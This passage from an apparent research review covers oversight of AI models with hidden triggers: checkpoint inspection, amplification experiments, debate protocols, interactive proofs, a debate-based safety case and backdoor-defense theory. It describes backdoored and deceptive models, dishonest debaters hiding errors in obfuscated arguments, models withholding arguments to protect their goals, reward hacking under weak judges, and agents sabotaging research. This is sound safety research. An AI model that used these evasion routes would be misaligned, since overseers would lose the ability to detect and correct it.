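If *M* has a hidden goal, the overseer's assistants may have it too. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and separates it from the oversight problem, which is whether an overseer that behaves acceptably could correct *M*. He wants people to take part in Amp(*M*), at least early on, so that it is more trustworthy than *M* alone. He also points out that the scheme doesn't have to work on a badly misaligned model if training never produces one.

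One way to keep training safe is to have an older model inspect newer ones. Let *M*ᵢ be a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that the developers trust, and let Amp(*M*ᵢ) be the amplified overseer built from it. Suppose that a new model could first deceive this overseer after *r* further training steps. The developers pause after *r* − 1 steps and have Amp(*M*ᵢ) inspect the new model.

If *r* is 1,025, there are 1,024 new checkpoints. Suppose the last one fails inspection. The overseer then inspects the middle one. If it passes, the trouble began in the second half, otherwise in the first. After ten halvings, the overseer has found a checkpoint that passes directly before one that fails. The developers go back to the one that passed and change how they train from there.

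The plan depends on *r*, which nobody knows how to measure. The plan allows for a model becoming unacceptable long before it can hide this from the old overseer, but a sudden jump in ability could make *r* much smaller than the developers think. Errors can also accumulate if each approved model goes into the next overseer. If each round has an independent 1 per cent chance of a wrong approval, the chance of at least one in a hundred rounds is 63 per cent. After a wrong approval, later rounds are no longer independent, because the overseer contains a bad model.

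*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a similar scheme of periodic inspections, in which the overseer is always at least as strong as the answers *M* has learned to imitate. *M* can still become stronger than the overseer by finding a more compact way to produce those answers. Even a stronger overseer could miss a bad goal if hiding one is easier than detecting it.

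### Four conditions for good oversight

Hubinger sets four conditions for Amp(*M*) to succeed, assuming the recursion problem is solved and Amp(*M*) is sincerely trying to find failures. Let ε be the largest chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that the developers will tolerate.

1. Whenever the overseer puts the chance of failure below ε, the true chance is below ε.
2. For any model whose chance of failure is above ε, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of this.
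3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. A good model exists that isn't too hard to find and that the overseer can confidently place below ε.

To meet the first condition, the overseer has to recognise unacceptable behaviour and give accurate probabilities, including for inputs it can't sample. It can stay unsure about most possible triggers, as long as its total uncertainty is low enough that a model could still pass.

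For the second condition, developers can allow a very wide range of descriptions, so a suitable one should exist, but *M* may mislead the overseer about what it is seeing. The third condition adds the difficulty of the search. Both conditions are easier to meet if the overseer starts out uncertain, because it then only has to remain unconvinced that a bad model is good, and nobody has to prove that the model is bad. If part of the model is unreadable, the adversary can name a plausible failure that the readable parts don't rule out.

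The fourth condition is the hardest because the same uncertainty now works against the developers. Suppose the overseer starts with a 10 per cent chance that a model will fail, and ε is 0.1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a good model must be about 111 times as likely as a bad one to produce the evidence the overseer sees. If every good model passes inspection, the inspection must let through fewer than one bad model in 111. If half the bad models passed, a clean inspection would lower the overseer's estimate only from 10 to 5.3 per cent.

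Opaque models can't supply such evidence, so developers have to discard the harmless ones too. Those harmless models could be most of the useful ones, and a competitor who skips the inspection can keep them. A good model would presumably try to make itself understood, which helps, but it may not be able to. Developers therefore have to find ways to make models readable without making them much less capable.

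### Three routes to transparency

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes three ways to understand a model. Developers can inspect the finished model with interpretability tools, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or choose an architecture that makes it more interpretable from the start. Hubinger expects to need some combination.

The overseer would want to know which facts the model uses without stating them, which conditions its decisions depend on, how it would act in situations nobody can construct, and, if it searches among possible plans, what objective it uses to choose one. For the RSA trigger, it would be most useful to learn that the model behaves well only when its input does not contain two numbers whose product is RSA-2048.

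One of Hubinger's sketches uses all three routes. Developers build a network with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search for plans and its objective. They inspect each part to check that it contains nothing else, and they reward the model during training for passing these inspections. The overseer then has to judge the objective, but only has to verify that the other parts favour no particular goal. Another researcher doubted that real systems would divide this neatly, since there may be many ways to be intelligent that don't fit these categories.

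In Hubinger's other sketch, the model has no objective and only predicts, and people read its internals to guide their own decisions. But good prediction may itself require searching for solutions. A commenter gave the example of forecasting Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new iPhone. A very capable predictor might work out how to solve an engineering problem to judge whether Apple's engineers had solved it.

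Relaxed adversarial training adds oversight to training. In Hubinger's 2020 version, developers reward *M* for imitating Amp(*M*) and penalize it according to the chance of catastrophe that Amp(*M*) estimates. Because the penalty applies throughout training rather than at intervals, as inspections do, it might steer the model away from deception before the model starts hiding the evidence.

If the penalty enforced myopia, *M* would have to choose each answer only for how close it is to the answer HCH would give. Constant oversight takes far more of the overseer's time, but it also trains models to pass the overseer's checks, so developers might have to discard fewer of them. Since training can also teach a model to hide its faults, Hubinger leaves open whether the method would make models more or less transparent overall.

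He also considers rewarding *M* when the person it assists approves of its answers, instead of training it by imitation. People may find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so *M* could become a more useful assistant. But it would also have an incentive to fool the person who is supposed to oversee it.

### Experiments on dividing up questions

Whatever tools the overseer has, amplification works only if someone can divide a hard question into easier ones that still address it. In the first experiments, by Christiano and colleagues, the method learned complex behaviour efficiently on algorithmic tasks. Seven years later, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

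Two studies from 2026 come closer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered them, passed the ones it was unsure about to people without special expertise, and combined the results. The researchers tested this on 191 questions where the model had little confidence in its overall answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on a very hard academic exam and 10 on factual searches, but fell by 41.7 on graduate-level science questions.

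The method brought no improvement on three sets of questions about deception. Each set had only roughly ten questions, so the score is less informative than the researchers' explanation, which is that the model broke the subject of a conversation into smaller questions instead of breaking down the question it was asked about that conversation. If an AI system had been giving gardening advice, the smaller questions were about gardening, and none were about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. An overseer asked whether a model is safe could make the same mistake by asking many sensible questions about the model's daily work and none about large numbers.

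In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a revised method in which the model states the overall objective, then explains how each smaller question serves it. The researchers took the most common answer from three raters for each of 3,957 questions. Accuracy rose from 62.5 per cent without help to 64.5 per cent with it.

Despite that small gain, raters who used the method did worse on the questions that the AI model Gemini got wrong, and this loss matters more for oversight. Working alone, Gemini was wrong on about 366 of every 1,000 questions. Unaided raters got about 132 of those right, but raters who used the method got only about 80. Their overall score still rose because they did better on the questions Gemini answered correctly. On plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, the raters' accuracy fell from 89.7 to 84.9 per cent.

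One likely reason is that the raters had little left to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, the assistant had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers, so they mostly reviewed its work. The comparison doesn't prove the method caused the decline. Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational, and on two of the eight datasets the benchmark model could search for information while the assistant couldn't.

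Both studies also reverse the roles in Christiano's proposal, where a person chooses the smaller questions and AI assistants answer them. A person looking for deception would probably have asked about it directly. But *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people may not be able to divide up very complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI system to break them into parts that a human-level AI can judge. If that system were hiding something, it could leave out the one question that mattered and still receive only correct answers.

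## Debate and interactive proofs as ways to strengthen the overseer

When an overseer's AI assistant leaves out a crucial question, a second system might raise it if rewarded for doing so. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed as a training method in 2018, is based on this idea. Two debaters compete in a zero-sum game for the verdict of a weaker judge.

### How a judge can learn of a trigger

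Suppose one AI debater, Alice, says a model has no failure input. Another, Bob, says the model will turn on its users if it reads the factors of RSA-2048, and he points to a part of the network that multiplies numbers from the input. Alice replies that this part only helps with spreadsheets. Bob answers that it also compares the product with a stored 617-digit number, and that a match switches off the model's honest behaviour. Alice says the stored number has nothing to do with RSA-2048. The judge compares it with the published number digit by digit, finds that they match, and rules for Bob.

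A real network is unlikely to store the number so neatly, but the mechanism is the same. The judge checked only one of the facts that Bob's case needs. The judge accepts the others because Alice, who would have gained by exposing a mistake in them, contested this one instead. Debate rewards Bob for looking for the trigger and helps him convince the judge once he finds it, but it doesn't make the trigger easier to find.

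To state this mathematically, let V be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question *x* and the statements made about it. Alice's answer is right if and only if

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … V(*x*, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = true

In words, she has an opening statement a₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (b₁), she has a further answer a₂, and so on until V confirms her claim. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the minimum number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and concludes that a few human judgements are enough even for complex tasks.

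The PSPACE result assumes debaters who always find the best next statement, however much computation that takes. Real AI systems can't do this, and a dishonest debater can exploit that limitation.

### Errors that neither debater can locate

Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

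*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with factoring. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of her statements is false. But if he could always say which one, he could keep narrowing the interval until he had factored RSA-2048.

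The trick doesn't depend on number theory. To defend a false claim F, Alice can pick any statement B that Bob can't settle, then assert "B implies F" and "if B implies F, then F", which together imply F. In ordinary logic exactly one of these two assertions is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false, so Bob can't tell which to attack. Alice can defend each assertion in the same way with a new B. After ten rounds of splitting, her argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

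The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments may be as long. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding the one false step among 1,024, the judge would have to check 973 of them.

In a debate about a model's safety, Bob can therefore be stuck in the same way as the overseer he is supposed to help. Alice might divide the network into a million parts and call each one harmless. Bob might have good general evidence against her, such as hidden goals found in most models trained the same way, but still be unable to name the harmful part. Amplification has the same weakness, because a hard question can break down into smaller ones that no assistant can answer.

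### Protocols that make hiding an error unprofitable

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win. The method assumes the full argument is short enough to write down. Writing it down for a program would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. For a neural network, it would mean explaining every part that could contain a trigger, and an overseer with that explanation would have little need for a debate.

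Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, keeps the argument short by having Bob estimate probabilities instead of naming the false subclaim. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was.

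Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01, so she earns almost nothing from an error that neither of them can locate.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on any small set of subclaims. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol errs toward rejecting claims.

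The proof has practical limits. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round, and at ten subclaims that factor is about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer to the question about the trigger. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

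*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages while covering the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice also says which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further.

Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a lie. This corresponds to ρ = 4. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it. He can object that this argument is too sensitive.

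Over *d* rounds, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions give him a 95 per cent chance. An argument with 99 subclaims at each of five levels would need about 9.5 billion checks to cover every branch.

Debate does not save work on the claim that matters most to an overseer, which is that the model has no trigger. This claim normally means that every part of the network is harmless, so one harmful part makes it false. If Alice divides the network into ten parts, and divides each part into ten again in every later round, then ρ is 10. After five rounds there are 100,000 parts and ρᵈ is also 100,000, so the debate takes at least as much work as inspecting them all. The opposite claim, that the model has a trigger, needs only one harmful part. Alice names that part, so ρ is 1 and Bob knows where to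 look.

These protocols are therefore much better suited to demonstrating a failure than to ruling one out. Li and colleagues also proved that, on a given problem, no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers can do substantially better. Getting around this limit requires a less sensitive argument for safety, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence, so that no single mistake overturns it. Nobody has shown that such an argument exists for hidden triggers.

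### Checking a single AI system

Debate also needs one debater to argue for the truth, which is a strong assumption if both are copies of an untrusted model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) instead uses a single AI system, the prover, which has to convince a weaker verifier. Computer scientists have studied such interactive proofs since the 1980s, but the classical results require an exact mathematical description of the whole computation. They fail if the computation consults an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see, such as a human expert.

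No efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore studied two special cases.

In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a verdict rests on 10,000 human judgements and would stay the same despite errors in up to 1 per cent of them. The prover commits to all 10,000 answers by sending a short digital fingerprint of the list, so it can't change them later. It also proves that the verdict follows from them. If the verdict is false, more than 100 of the answers must be false. The verifier checks 200 at random, and the chance of missing every false one is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Repeating the procedure reduces this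 chance.

In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines meet in at most one. If the prover misreports the oracle, checking it at one random point will therefore almost certainly reveal the error. Any database can be rewritten as such a polynomial, but the verifier must then be able to evaluate it at points that correspond to no entry in the database. It is hard to see what such an evaluation would mean for human judgement.

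Both cases assume that the verifier knows which procedure the prover should carry out and lacks only the time to do it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar protocols could exist for tasks whose procedure the verifier can't describe. Finding failure inputs is currently such a task, because nobody can write down a procedure that would find every trigger in a large network if it ran for long enough. The prover therefore has no specified procedure that it could prove it carried out.

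*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses another advantage of running the prover on the verifier's own computers. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. Because the prover has no memory of the first question, it can't adjust its second answer to fit, and must answer as if it had fixed a complete record in advance. This rewinding replaces the cryptography that Chen and colleagues needed and reduces the verifier's work, though the computation must still be robust.

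Guan and colleagues tested the method with an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation asks the classifier about many different sets of pixels from one image and takes a majority vote. The largest version uses about 67 million queries. The verifier typically needed about 76, and took an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly. The experiment measured how much computation checking takes and didn't test whether the method could catch a dishonest AI system in practice. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset, so an AI agent with access to files or the internet would need careful isolation.

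Human verifiers make mistakes as well. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, and the person wrongly fails a true claim on 1 per cent of checks. After five checks, the person accepts at most about 3 per cent of false claims and about 95 per cent of true ones. But if each check exposes a false claim only 1 per cent of the time, the person needs 299 checks to accept fewer than 5 per cent of false claims, and would then accept only about 5 per cent of true ones.

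The person also has to know that chance in advance. If a conference schedule with 100 requirements has a conflict, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 100 chance of revealing it. The overseer doesn't know the chance that a question about a model's internals will reveal a trigger, so even a long series of reassuring answers can't guarantee that there is none.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

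*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Inspecting a model is closer to this last case, because the judge can have all the weights and still not understand them.

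Carro and colleagues ran newer experiments with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI system argued for an assigned answer and the judge could question it. Accuracy there did not change significantly, going from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent.

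The judges improved, but they were still wrong 42 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Groups that weighted their members' votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant.

AI judges benefited less reliably. When not told to hold a particular prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This weakens the case for replacing human judges with weaker AI models to save time.

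In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI judges assess a stronger model's solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model defended each solution, and in the debate condition a critic also said whether it was right. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, which had no critic. The score weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally, and most of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones.

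In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once a critic had spoken, those judges also checked the solution far less often and tended just to summarise the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that listening to Bob won't help if he is no better than the judge at recognising a trigger. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

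### Training debaters

Debate is meant to be a training method, and training makes the judge's task harder because the debaters learn what persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model presented solutions to the judge without a debate, it soon learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

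When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

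The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end this way unless developers restrict the debaters. If such a critic looked for failure inputs, it would convince the judge that safe models were dangerous. But a word limit could also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated trigger.

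Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy may exist without training ever finding it. They also show that mistakes by the judge can do more harm in debate than in standard online learning, where *k* wrong labels cause roughly *k* extra mistakes. They constructed debate problems that a learner could master with only *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but where *k* wrong verdicts cause on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. With *d* = 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause about a thousand mistakes. These are worst cases, and the experiments so far don't show how common they are. They also constructed problems that opposing debaters can't learn at all but cooperating ones can learn after a constant number of mistakes.

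### What a safety case based on debate leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for, say, twelve hours and hands over a paper, after which the developers reset everything. The paper's main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research.

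The argument consists of four claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible. An agent that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers. Its error rate stays low during deployment because the developers keep debating its answers and retraining it. The few remaining errors can't cause a disaster.

The last claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them, or 0.1 per cent, are bad. That is tolerable if sabotage takes a hundred bad actions, but the case fails if one is enough. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument breaks down in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't count as low-stakes.

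Debates on sampled questions, like ordinary tests, don't show how a model behaves on kinds of input that nobody has sampled. A model with the RSA trigger could be honest in every training debate. Retraining during deployment would correct the model only after the factors had appeared and it had started to fail, which is acceptable only if the first few failures do little harm.

The first claim needs an exploration guarantee, which is Buhl and colleagues' term for evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward by leaving some arguments untried. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model that wanted to protect its current goals could avoid certain arguments, even winning ones, to keep training from strengthening them. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Bob soon finds arguments that cut her reward sharply, the debaters hadn't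 been exploring properly. Developers could also estimate how much a trusted model would gain from further exploration, or study models trained to hold back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind wouldn't reveal the RSA trigger by itself, because having the trigger doesn't reduce the model's reward during training. The guarantee becomes useful if developers also hold debates about the model's own failure inputs and reward Bob for exposing one. If Bob is a copy of the model and can describe the trigger, he would lose reward by staying silent, which an exploration guarantee would rule out. The guarantee wouldn't help if the model responds to the trigger without being able to describe it, or if Bob can't prove his claim to the judge.

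For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating each action before the agent carries it out, which could stop even the first bad action. But when both debaters are copies of the agent and read the same input, the trigger could switch on the hidden behaviour in the agent and both debaters. To prevent this, developers would have to keep the trigger away from the debaters without knowing what it is.

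## What theory says about recovering a hidden trigger from a model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. To keep the trigger away from a model, developers have to recognise it when it arrives. They don't have to write the trigger themselves, and they may not need to know beforehand that the model has one. The theory of backdoors covers all three tasks, but a method that solves one may be useless for another.

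### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

| Task | What success means | For the RSA-2048 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling whether the model has a trigger at all | Reporting that some input would switch on a hidden behaviour |
| Production | Writing an input that contains the trigger | Writing down the factors |
| Reconstruction | Finding the rule that separates triggers from other inputs | Finding that the model checks for two numbers whose product is RSA-2048 |
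| Flagging | Telling whether one particular input contains the trigger | Stopping a news article that contains the factors |

Anyone who can produce a trigger can prove it exists by running the model on it. An overseer who has reconstructed the rule for recognizing triggers knows that the model has one, and can flag it when it arrives if the rule is quick to apply, but may still be unable to produce one. Relaxed adversarial training requires reconstructing the rule, because the adversary has to submit the rule as its pseudo-input. Flagging requires the least knowledge in advance, but it gives developers no warning before the trigger arrives.

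*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2022 proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can be deliberately built with a trigger that no efficient inspector can find. If those assumptions hold, no efficient detection method can work on every model. It is not known how often models with triggers are this hard to inspect.

The assumptions are roughly that standard post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers, is secure. Nobody has proved this. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of this encryption. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), one paper contains a quantum algorithm that outperforms earlier methods, but only at sizes far larger than those in use. Anthropic lost some long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic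 structure and gained some in lattices without it. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) adds that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, so an inspector could not use it.

### A game with a random trigger

Because of the limit on detection, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies flagging instead. It sets up a game between an attacker, who plants a trigger, and a defender, who has the overseer's job. The model is a function that outputs 0 or 1, and the trigger is a single input.

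1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function *f* from a class of functions F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger *x*\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from F. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's complete description, can draw more inputs from D to see how the function labels them, and must accept or reject the input.

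The defender wins if it accepts an ordinary input or rejects the trigger, so random guessing wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. They would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use a point of disagreement as the trigger. Either function could equally be the original, so the defender could not tell which one had the backdoor.

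The attacker also has to choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger early could make it the special input of the original function, then give the backdoored function a different special input at random. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would almost always receive a function with a random special input, along with some other random input on which it outputs 0, and so could only guess which function it had been given.

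If the attacker has to choose the original function first, the trigger is almost certainly an input on which that function outputs 0. The backdoored function must then output 1 on the trigger, so the defender can catch the trigger by rejecting every input that gets a 1.

### Flexible classes are harder to defend

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the flexibility of F. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures that flexibility as the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for the rest can give any single number either label, but they can't label 3 with a 1 and 5 with a 0, so their VC dimension is 1. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to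 their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost sure of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

Their full proof gives explicit constants. If *d* is the VC dimension, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15*d*ε and at most 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε, except that it never falls below one half. With these constants and *d* = 1,000, the limits are:

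| Largest share of inputs that may differ (ε) | Best confidence is at least | Best confidence is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

If a network with a trillion parameters had a VC dimension of a trillion, the same constants would guarantee 98.5 per cent only when ε was at most 10⁻¹⁵.

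The upper limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker picks *d* inputs that the class can label in every possible way, then gives one of them most of the probability and each of the others probability ε. The original function labels those others at random. If one of them becomes the trigger, the attacker flips its label. A random labelling with one label flipped still looks random, so the defender can only guess on every input except the common one.

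### Predicting the original function by vote

The lower limit comes from a method in which the defender predicts how the original function would have labelled the input. If the suspect function gives a different label, the input is probably the trigger.

The defender predicts an input's label from a sample of random inputs labeled by the suspect function. Given *m* − 1 such examples, a method published in 1994 keeps the error rate at or below *d*/*m*. A larger sample therefore gives better predictions, but is also more likely to include an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. Christiano and colleagues set *m* at about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including such an input at or below one fifth. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's label.

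With *d* = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, *m* is about 200,000 and the prediction error is at most 0.5 per cent. No more than a fifth of the samples should be contaminated, so the chance that contaminated samples make up a quarter of 2,000 votes is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. If they don't, the defender misses the trigger only if ordinary prediction errors spoil another quarter of the votes, which has a chance of at most 4*d*/*m*, or 2 per cent. The chance of rejecting an ordinary input is at most 2*d*/*m*, or 1 per cent. These two bounds average 1.5 per cent, which gives the 98.5 per cent in the table.

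This works because, when ε is so small, the backdoored function must be unusual for its class, and learning from a modest sample replaces it with a more typical one. The defender can get a similar effect without learning from samples. They pick a random function from F, giving more weight to functions close to the suspect one, and compare the two functions' labels. This method's guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor.

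### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so a real defender needs something faster. Some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in them from random labelled examples to any desired accuracy. The defender can use that algorithm in the vote, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

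A function class can be easy to defend even when no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues found such classes, including one that is easy to defend because the defender can see any planted exception in the function's description. These examples are artificial and rely on a huge supply of random bits. It is an open question whether any natural class has the same property.

Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, are about as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attack on circuits of polynomial size. This is true even if the backdoored circuit differs from the original on only one input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win in that case, because ε is exponentially small. An efficient defender has enough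 information to flag the trigger but can't process that information in time.

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth *d*, meaning after *d* checks, with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *j* in the original tree and depth *k* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these inputs make up at least 2⁻ʲ × 2⁻ᵏ of the total. The trees can disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, so *j* or *k* must be large. It is usually *k*, because the original tree has a limited number of leaves, so a random input rarely reaches a deep one.

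The defender therefore only has to count the checks an input goes through. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves, an ε below 10⁻¹⁰ and a target confidence of 99 per cent, the defender rejects any input that goes through 17 or more checks. This defence is as fast as running the tree once and needs no samples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer.

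### Removing a trigger without finding it

Developers may be able to disable a trigger without doing any of the four tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the results, so that the *u*s cancel. Each of the three steps has a 15 per cent chance of error, so an attempt fails at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

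If an attacker had planted a wrong answer for one particular sum, the user would still get the right answer, because the procedure almost never gives the model that exact sum. The attacker may choose the trigger here, which the defence game forbids, but the correct answers must come from nature and have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple Boolean functions. Extending this to a language model would be a large step, since there is no known way to split a news article into random pieces whose acceptable responses add up to an acceptable response to the whole.

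### Learning the rule from labelled examples

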